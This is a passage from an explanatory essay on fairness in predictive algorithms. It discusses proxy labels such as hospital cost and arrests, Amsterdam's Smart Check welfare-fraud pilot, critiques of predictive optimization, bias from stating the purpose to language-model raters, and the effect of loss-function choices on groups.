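The right-hand column is the fairer test because two of the four interfaces showed participants the language model's scores, and Guo and colleagues then used the same scores to judge the results. Participants who relied on the scores they saw would do well by that measure. To check the scores, Guo and colleagues had four students compare 30 pairs of candidates for each task. On mental health, the language model agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,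 of 0.44 against 0.45). On academic performance, it agreed with them better than they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.49). When Guo and colleagues recalculated relevance from the participants' own judgements, the effects shrank by about a third, and the difference between the combined ranking and no recommendations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Guo and colleagues also partly built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the experiment. For the mental health task, they chose survey answers that showed it. For the academic task, they reused the same data under new names, giving the most relevant name to the answer that was hardest to predict. The experiment therefore shows what people do when the two goals conflict, but not how often they conflict in real projects. The researchers also accept that professionals, who know their field better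 than students do, might pay less attention to the sensitivity figure. But professionals face the same imbalance, because software can report a model's sensitivity immediately, while somebody has to argue about its relevance.

### The case against predicting at all

Everyone in that experiment had to choose something to predict, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) questions whether prediction is the right task. The paper uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college that admits applicants by the first-year grades a model predicts for them would qualify. A college with a fixed test-score cut-off wouldn't, because it uses no machine learning. Neither would a college whose model imitates its admissions officers, because the model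 doesn't predict a future event.

Wang and colleagues make seven objections to such systems. The most basic is that a good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. Suppose two students are equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first enrolled but wouldn't help the second, yet a model of dropout risk gives them the same score. Prediction can also narrow the choice of actions. Reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances, but a court that has bought a risk score may consider only whom to detain.

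Several objections concern accuracy. Training data often come from places unlike those that use the system. Courts across the United States use the Public Safety Assessment, which was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so judges detain too many people. Some events may be impossible for anyone to predict. One study found that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. People also change their behaviour in response to a system. A proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant failed partly because it would have rewarded patients whose kidneys stopped working sooner.

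The remaining objections are that the target may be a poor proxy, that error rates may differ between groups in ways no algorithm can fix, and that a proper appeals system would use up the savings from automation. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization should count as illegitimate unless its developers can answer all seven objections. They say civil society currently has to prove that each new system does harm. They ask less of a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements than of a court choosing whom to detain, because people can't choose a different court.

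Wang and colleagues tested the seven objections against eight systems, chosen from 47 because they were widespread and the decisions involved mattered a great deal. They judged that every objection applied to every system, but in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial, including all seven for a model that prices life insurance. They attribute this largely to secretive companies and a lack of published research. That is plausible, but it also means their conclusions are less well supported for insurance than for criminal justice, where researchers have had more evidence to work with.

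Defenders of these systems reply that human decisions are predictions too, and often worse ones. A judge who refuses bail is predicting that the defendant will flee or commit a crime, usually without explaining how she reached that prediction. Human judgement varies from day to day and can be prejudiced. Some researchers think a biased algorithm is easier to correct than a biased person. Johnson and Zhang, in a paper that Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that written eligibility rules for government programs are also flawed, because they are crude and interest groups can get their favourite categories added.

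This reply is somewhat persuasive, because several of the seven objections also apply to people. Judges have no better record of crime than arrests, and they can't foresee an impulsive act either. The COMPAS result suggests that the tool adds little, but the study compared the tool with members of the public, so it doesn't show that judges do better.

The two sides also disagree about how often a decision needs only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors have argued that many policy decisions resemble the decision to carry an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain but doesn't affect the rain. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which is a waste for patients who die before they recover. They calculated that giving the surgeries of the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery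 for 38,533 patients who would have lived. Wang and colleagues point out that nearly four people would be wrongly delayed for each futile operation avoided, and that risk of death doesn't show who would benefit most from surgery. But the operations would go to other patients who also need them, so the delays aren't a pure loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their objection is weaker if doctors use the model only to reconsider the riskiest 1%.

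They suggest replacing some predictive systems with a lottery among qualified applicants, or with public categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to older people because they were more likely to die, so the categories included a prediction. Health workers also got early priority, partly as a reward for the risks they had taken. A ranking by risk of death would have left out that reason, and the public would have found the ranking much harder to argue about.

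Both sides could accept that the useful comparison is between whole decision-making procedures. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes roughly this view, treating the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy. By that standard, even for a very accurate model, there has to be evidence that people are better off than they were under the old procedure. Amsterdam is one of the few governments that have tried to find out before committing to a system.

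### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because a national system for spotting childcare benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of it and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

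In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first check, so that the city would run fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

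The city took unusual care over fairness. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a job. Its fairness standard was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

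Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical account. The city trained the model on past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. On the same test the gap nearly disappeared, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications from June to August 2023.

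| Who made the decision | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city ended the project in November 2023, after almost 1,600 applications and about half a million euros.

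The model flagged too many applicants for investigation because suspicious cases were much more common in its training data than among applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but it has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. Its analysis depends on totals that the city calculated from data it couldn't legally release, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own results. Some of the staff wanted another year to improve the model, and a three-month pilot can't show that they would have failed.

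The pilot supports Wang and colleagues' warning about training data that don't match the people a system is used on. It is a weaker test of their whole argument, because Smart Check barely fits their definition. Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained errors, which is easier in principle than predicting someone's future.

Their opponents can point to the table's first row. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, observed that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city had already found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city has several times postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. On the evidence so far, the model was about as good as the caseworkers at picking cases, and biased in the same direction. When the results are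 that close, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. The city was right to stop if the developers had to, but if nobody did, it had as much reason to reform its caseworkers as to abandon the model.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had objected before there were any results. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city accepted some of the committee's advice about the model, including leaving out age, but did not drop the project. Elected members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, when the city had already been working on it for years.

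The finding that caseworkers were biased didn't address these critics' objections. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the Pulitzer Center story's reporters that her group had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of people on welfare. A fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would have done little about these problems. Better procedures may not win over opponents either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged public bodies to stop using them even before a ban, according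 to van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026).

Not all the critics objected to algorithms in general. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought Smart Check was a bad idea that no amount of testing could fix. But he also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied. Such a system would make mistakes too, and might overlook some groups more than others, but the people it wrongly picked out would receive an unnecessary offer of help rather than the visit from an investigator that Smart Check could lead to.

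## Choosing what to predict

Amsterdam had records of which past investigations had been worthwhile. Many organisations have no record of what they want to predict, so they train their models on a proxy. If the proxy understates the true quantity more for one group than for another, the model will treat that group worse even if it predicts the proxy perfectly. Researchers call this label choice bias. The best-known case is an algorithm that American hospitals used when choosing patients for extra care.

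### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States run "care management" programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. These programs are expensive, so health systems buy software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

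Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers can usually see only an algorithm's results, but they also had its inputs, the target it was trained on and the patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and bills but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

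The hospital wanted the score to reflect health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. One can therefore ask whether the score means the same thing for both races in two different ways. Let R be the score, C the patient's cost in the following year, and H the patient's health, which Obermeyer and colleagues measured mainly by counting active chronic conditions. E stands for an average. The score is equally calibrated for cost if, at every score r,

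E[C | R = r, black] = E[C | R = r, white],

and equally calibrated for health if

E[H | R = r, black] = E[H | R = r, white].

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal later costs. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia, so the health gap doesn't depend on measuring health by the number of conditions.

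Both results can be true because black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Their care cost $1,801 less a year on average when patients were matched by number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when they were matched by specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a black doctor.

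A little algebra shows why more accurate predictions wouldn't have helped. Suppose that each chronic condition adds s dollars to anyone's yearly bill, and that black patients' bills are d dollars lower at any given level of illness. If a is the bill of a white patient with no chronic conditions, then

E[C | R = r, white] = a + s × E[H | R = r, white]

E[C | R = r, black] = a + s × E[H | R = r, black] − d.

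Calibration for cost makes the left-hand sides equal, and subtracting one line from the other gives

E[H | R = r, black] − E[H | R = r, white] = d/s.

If each additional condition adds $2,000 to a patient's bills, and black patients' bills are $1,800 lower than those of white patients with the same number of conditions, then black patients have 0.9 more conditions than white patients with the same predicted cost. Real bills don't rise by the same amount with each condition. But in this simplified version the gap depends only on those two dollar amounts, and predicting costs more accurately doesn't change either one.

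### Retraining the model on other labels

To measure how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own, using the same method for each and still leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained on two-thirds of the data and used the rest to see which patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

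| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. It also reduced the group's share of all spending from 16.5% to 12.1%, which is a real loss if the purpose is to find expensive patients but hardly matters if it is to find sick ones. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a team that compared them only on accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

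People often quote a different figure from the same study, a rise in the black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that started with the commercial algorithm's own top 3%. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a black patient just below it, and swapped them if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's race and actual illnesses, while the retrained models had to predict illness without knowing race. The 46.5% therefore shows how far the commercial algorithm was from treating equally sick patients alike at the cut-off, while the 26.7% shows what a hospital might achieve by changing the label. The abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* gives only the simulated figure, which is probably why people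 confuse the two.

The hospital's doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly didn't. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The repeat analysis confirmed the direction of the bias in a much larger population, but we can't tell from a total how much sicker the average black patient was.

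Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of the real records, and other researchers have reanalysed it. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used it to train a model that predicts cost, and again found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Unlike the original algorithm, their model was also miscalibrated for cost, with white patients having higher costs than black patients at a given score. Such reanalyses can show that the argument holds under other methods, but not that other hospitals have the same gap.

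*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares the same kinds of label using a different measure, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. But among lower-risk patients, the races differed whichever label the researchers used.

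### The case for predicting cost

The developers had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future bills might offer the largest savings. Insurers already have good records of cost, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

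This defence is weak because, according to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, the programs don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost. The top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the total-cost model's top group, and included about 50% more black patients.

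The hospital wants to find the patients whom the program would help most, and counting chronic conditions doesn't quite measure that either. The benefit is the difference between a patient's health with the program and the same patient's health without it. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but they may not, just as tutoring wouldn't prevent every high-risk student from dropping out. To test the assumption, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the program, ideally by assigning places at random. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that using cost as the label leads to unequal treatment of equally sick patients, but their experiment can't show whether a model trained on illness would direct help to the patients who would benefit most.

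Counts of chronic conditions also include only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses may be missing from the records, and the true gap at the 97th percentile would be wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for black patients against 3.8 for white patients.

### Testing a measure of health need

Psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt methods from these fields to machine learning. They argue that many of the harms researchers blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way someone chose to measure it. To find such mismatches, they propose one test of reliability (whether a measurement is repeatable)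 and seven of construct validity (whether it is right). They apply several of these tests to the hospital algorithm, and the table applies all eight.

| Test | Question | Yearly cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measurement stay the same while the construct does? | Doubtful, since one planned operation can multiply a stable patient's bills |
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
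| Content validity | Does the measure capture all of the construct and nothing else? | No, since bills also reflect access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Partly, since it rises with illness but by different amounts for each race |
| Discriminant validity | Is it free of other constructs that it shouldn't capture? | No, since race affects the bills of equally sick people |
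| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of the measure? | Partly, since the same predicted cost goes with worse health in black patients |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Weakly, since it understates the health gap between the races |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | Healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker black patients |

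Cost easily passes for a valid measure on its face because it looks plausible, which may be why so few people questioned it. Jacobs and Wallach regard this face validity as necessary but far from sufficient. Content validity is more demanding. It requires the team to say which understanding of a disputed construct it means, include the right components, and combine them in the right way. A yearly bill weights each illness by the price of its treatment, so an untreated illness adds nothing to it, however dangerous it is.

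The averages in Obermeyer and colleagues' data show the problem with hypothesis validity. Researchers expect black Americans to have greater health needs on average because of long-standing inequalities. The hospital's black patients cost about 12% more than its white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), a difference in the expected direction, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

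Tests of convergent validity can also mislead. If the hospital had compared its scores with those from another company's cost-based algorithm, the two sets would probably have agreed, but this would not have shown that either was valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing one poorly validated measure with another gives a false sense of security.

Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting a measure's consequences as part of its validity. They argue that measurements change the world they describe and shape how people understand the construct. Not everyone would accept this, since a thermometer can be accurate even if a doctor misuses the reading. Someone who judges validity separately from consequences could still refuse to use a measure that does harm.

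The tests have no pass mark, because validity is a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach also applied them to the hospital algorithm after Obermeyer and colleagues had found the fault. They claim that developers could have anticipated such harms. This is plausible, since the developers had patients' diagnoses, but it is easier to choose the right test once the fault is known.

### Why test data can't reveal the fault

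Before releasing a model, developers normally check its predictions against records held out of training. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* why this check misses label choice bias. They divide model building into a measurement step and a prediction step. Let Y\* be the outcome people care about and Y the recorded proxy. In the measurement step, the team decides how to estimate Y\* from its records, often by assuming without discussion that Y\* = Y. In the prediction step, it trains a model to predict that estimate from the inputs X.

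Held-out records contain X and Y but not Y\*, so they can be used to test only the prediction step. A larger test set has the same limitation. If the hospital had tested Obermeyer and colleagues' three models by how much spending they captured, the model trained on total cost would have scored highest.

Fairness checks fail for the same reason, and relying on them can do further damage. Mhasawade and colleagues imagine a team that notices the cost gap in their synthetic data and tries to close it by giving the model each patient's race. This closes the cost gap between black and white patients at the 55th percentile but widens the gap in chronic conditions. Black patients cost less than white patients with otherwise similar records, so a model that uses race gives them lower scores.

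Guerdan and colleagues recommend two partial remedies. The first is to train a model on one proxy and check it against several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The second is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which a team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still worry them. For example, a perfect predictor of hospital bills would still give low scores to sick people who rarely see a doctor. The test needs no data, but it depends on someone on the team knowing that such people exist.

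Checking proxies against each other requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to proceed without one. This is a serious problem when every available record comes from the same institution, as in criminal justice.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

The risk tools that American courts use learn from arrests and convictions, because nobody has a full record of crimes. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition includes innocent people who are arrested and leaves out people who reoffend but aren't caught.

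The errors would matter less if they were random, but whom the police arrest depends partly on where they patrol. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle which found that black people delivering drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people doing the same because police were concentrated in certain areas. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that ticket rates varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how fast people drove.

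Zanger-Tishler and colleagues question the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Suppose the police make an arrest for half of offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and for a fifth elsewhere. Of two people with two past arrests each, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed about four offences, and the one from elsewhere about ten. If people's behaviour tends towards an average of six offences, the first might commit five next year and the second eight. The expected number of arrests is then 2.5 for the first person (half of five) and 1.6 for the second (a fifth of eight).

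A model that uses neighbourhood data will correctly predict more arrests for the person who commits fewer crimes. If the model uses only arrest records, it will give both people the same score, which is wrong but closer to how much crime each commits.

The general result compares a full model with a shorter one. Let Y be actual offending, Y′ arrest, X the inputs that both models use, and Z the extra input. The full model predicts F = E[Y′ | X, Z] and the short model predicts S = E[Y′ | X]. The difference between their average squared errors in predicting actual offending is

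E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]} − 2 E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

The part in braces measures how much Z helps to predict arrest, and it is never negative. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, the full model's predictions tend to rise with actual offending. If they tend to move in opposite directions, it is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the full model does worse. This often gives a simple rule, which is to leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

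Applying the rule requires knowing how neighbourhood relates to actual crime, which the records don't show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained both kinds of model to predict rearrest, using 25,918 felony arrests from one large American county, but had to simulate who really reoffended under a range of assumptions. The short model predicted simulated crime better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The full model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The study shows that better predictions of arrest are not evidence of better predictions of crime, though it doesn't prove that courts should ignore neighbourhoods.

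They also tried the idea on the synthetic hospital data. A cost model with 150 inputs included patients' demographics and past spending, and a shorter one with 128 used only their current health. At every program size, the shorter model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more black patients. A hospital that can't change its label might therefore do some good by removing inputs that predict bills better than they predict illness.

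Jacobs and Wallach are more critical of using arrests, arguing that a tool trained on them can only make racist policing worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of harm depends partly on the inputs. But removing the neighbourhood from the inputs doesn't make arrests an accurate measure of crime. Someone whom the police stop more often will still have a longer record, and the model without the neighbourhood will still use that record.

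### When users want to know what would have happened

A label can record something other than the intended target, as when hospital bills stand in for illness or arrests for crime. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a problem that can remain even when the label accurately records the right kind of thing.

In 1995 a team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Rich Caruana was building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network did this well, but a more readable model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on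 the model might have sent asthmatics home.

The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care. The records counted the deaths correctly, but they reflected how likely each patient was to die given the care that patient actually got. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arises when decision makers want to know about a counterfactual, a situation that didn't occur, but the labels describe what did occur.

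More records from the same hospital wouldn't have helped, because its doctors would have kept treating asthmatics first. More accurate death records wouldn't have helped either. To correct the model, the team has to specify what it wants to hold constant, then use medical knowledge and causal inference to estimate how the real situation differed from that. The team could answer the question with an experiment that withheld intensive care from asthmatics, but no hospital could ethically run it.

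Tal borrows this approach from metrology, the science of measurement. Scientists define the second by the behaviour of a completely undisturbed caesium atom, but no such atom exists. Those who run atomic clocks therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the clock would do at zero density. Tal thinks developers should likewise report a medical model's accuracy relative to the outcome doctors want to know about, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of its rate of agreement with the labels.

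If accuracy is measured this way, correcting the pneumonia model would make it both fairer to asthmatics and more accurate. Tal concludes that target specification bias doesn't fit the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which seems right for this case. It's less clear how often a team could do the calculation, since medicine has no theory as detailed as the physics of an atomic clock. Tal also accepts that methods for reporting such results in machine learning are still at an early stage.

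Patients, doctors and insurers may also disagree about which counterfactual matters, because they can want different things held constant. A hospital that only wanted to forecast its number of deaths would have been right to use Caruana's original model.

Guerdan and colleagues put both these problems and poor proxies into one causal framework. They draw a diagram with arrows between the inputs, the decision, the true outcome and the recorded proxy, and identify five ways the labels can be misleading.

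| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the true outcome | Arrest stands in for crime |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Intensive care saved asthmatics |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after certain decisions | Courts can observe rearrest only among people they release |
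| Selection bias | Past decision makers treated some groups differently, so the records cover the groups unevenly | A court that rarely released young men knows little about how they behave after release |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor chose a treatment after seeing a test result that the model never receives |

A better proxy fixes only the problem in the first row. The other four arise when the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone sees it, as it usually can in hospitals, courts and banks. They don't arise when someone estimates the calories in a photographed meal, because the estimate doesn't change the food. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies of people working with algorithms have often used tasks like this. Only a small fraction of the experiments they reviewed examined anything related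 to faulty target variables, so success in those experiments is weak evidence of success in courts or hospitals.

### Language models as measuring instruments

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to produce measurements, such as ratings of how positive a document is. Guo and colleagues, for example, had a language model score the relevance of possible targets. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that judge the quality of other text. It distinguishes random from systematic error, which is useful here because repeating a question can reveal that a model's ratings vary, but not that they are all wrong in the same direction.

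Researchers may introduce systematic error by mentioning their purpose in a model's instructions. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In half of the tests, they added a sentence saying that they would later use the score to predict the company's stock returns in a particular month. The instructions were otherwise identical. The planned use of the score doesn't change what is in the transcript, so the extra sentence shouldn't have affected the scores.

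Cao and colleagues tested this by calculating the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores each month and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The test covered January 2022 to December 2024, and the model's training data ended in October 2023.

| Instructions | Monthly return before the training data ended | Monthly return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not mentioned | 1.069% | 2.239% |
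| Purpose mentioned | 1.552% | 2.269% |

Mentioning the purpose raised the return by almost half a percentage point a month in the period covered by the model's training data, but made a negligible difference afterwards. If the extra sentence had helped the model read the transcripts better, the advantage should have continued. Cao and colleagues infer that the sentence pushed the scores towards patterns the model had learned from data about the same period. They found similar results when they asked for scores of competitive pressure and said they would use them to predict earnings.

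This makes it harder to test a measure's predictive validity. A researcher who compared both sets of scores with stock returns from 2022 would have preferred the contaminated scores, those produced with knowledge of the purpose, because they predicted returns better. In a stricter test that forecast each month's returns using only earlier data, the contaminated scores lost accuracy relative to the others after the model's training data ended.

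Cao and colleagues blame the researcher's instructions more than the algorithm. They recommend keeping the purpose out of the instructions where possible, and testing measures on events that happened after the model's training data ended. That may not be enough, since they suspect a model could also infer the purpose from earlier messages or the wording of the task. They tested only one small model, whose training data ended three years ago, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

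The study didn't look at unfairness between groups of people, but the same design could produce it. An employer might ask a language model to rate communication skills in interview transcripts and tell it that the ratings will be used to predict who gets promoted. If the model has learned that men have been promoted more often, the ratings might shift in their favour, and checking them against the firm's past promotions could make the shift look like an improvement.

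## Loss functions, error costs and decision thresholds

A team with a sound label still has to choose a loss function, which scores the model's errors during training. Two teams with the same records, label and inputs can produce models that treat people differently if they choose different loss functions. Even with identical models, they can make different decisions if they set different thresholds.

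### Averages and the worst-off group

Suppose a clinic wants one standard appointment length. Nine out of ten patients need 10 minutes, and the tenth needs an interpreter and takes 20. The booking software doesn't record who needs an interpreter, so its model must predict the same length, c, for everyone.

The usual loss function for predicting a quantity is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. For this clinic it is

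0.9(c − 10)² + 0.1(c − 20)²,

which is smallest when c is the overall average, 11 minutes. The clinic could instead use minimax training, which looks for the prediction that minimises the loss of whichever group has the larger loss. That prediction is 15 minutes.

| What training minimises | Prediction | Squared error for the majority | Squared error for the minority | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
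| Average squared error | 11 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Squared error of the worse-off group | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

For every ten patients, moving from 15 minutes to 11 lowers the squared error by 24 for each of nine and raises it by 56 for the other. Someone who minimises the average accepts this change because the total reduction of 216 exceeds the increase of 56. Someone who minimises the worse-off group's loss rejects it, however many people gain. They don't think small improvements for well-served patients can make up for a large loss to badly served ones, and the appointment records can't show which of the two people is right.

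If the clinic minimised the average size of the errors without squaring them, the best prediction would be 10 minutes, regardless of how much time the minority needed. Both formulas also penalise a slot that is five minutes too short as much as one that is five minutes too long. The short slot can be worse, because the patient might go home without a diagnosis, whereas a doctor with five spare minutes can answer letters.

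Minimax training can make predictions much worse for other groups when one group is harder to predict. Suppose half of the appointments with an interpreter take 12 minutes and half take 28. They still average 20 minutes, but any single prediction for them has a mean squared error of at least 64. The minimax prediction rises to 18.2 minutes, which wastes about eight minutes in nine out of ten appointments. Compared with a prediction of 11 minutes, it lowers the minority's mean squared error from 145 to 67 but raises the majority's from 1 to 67.

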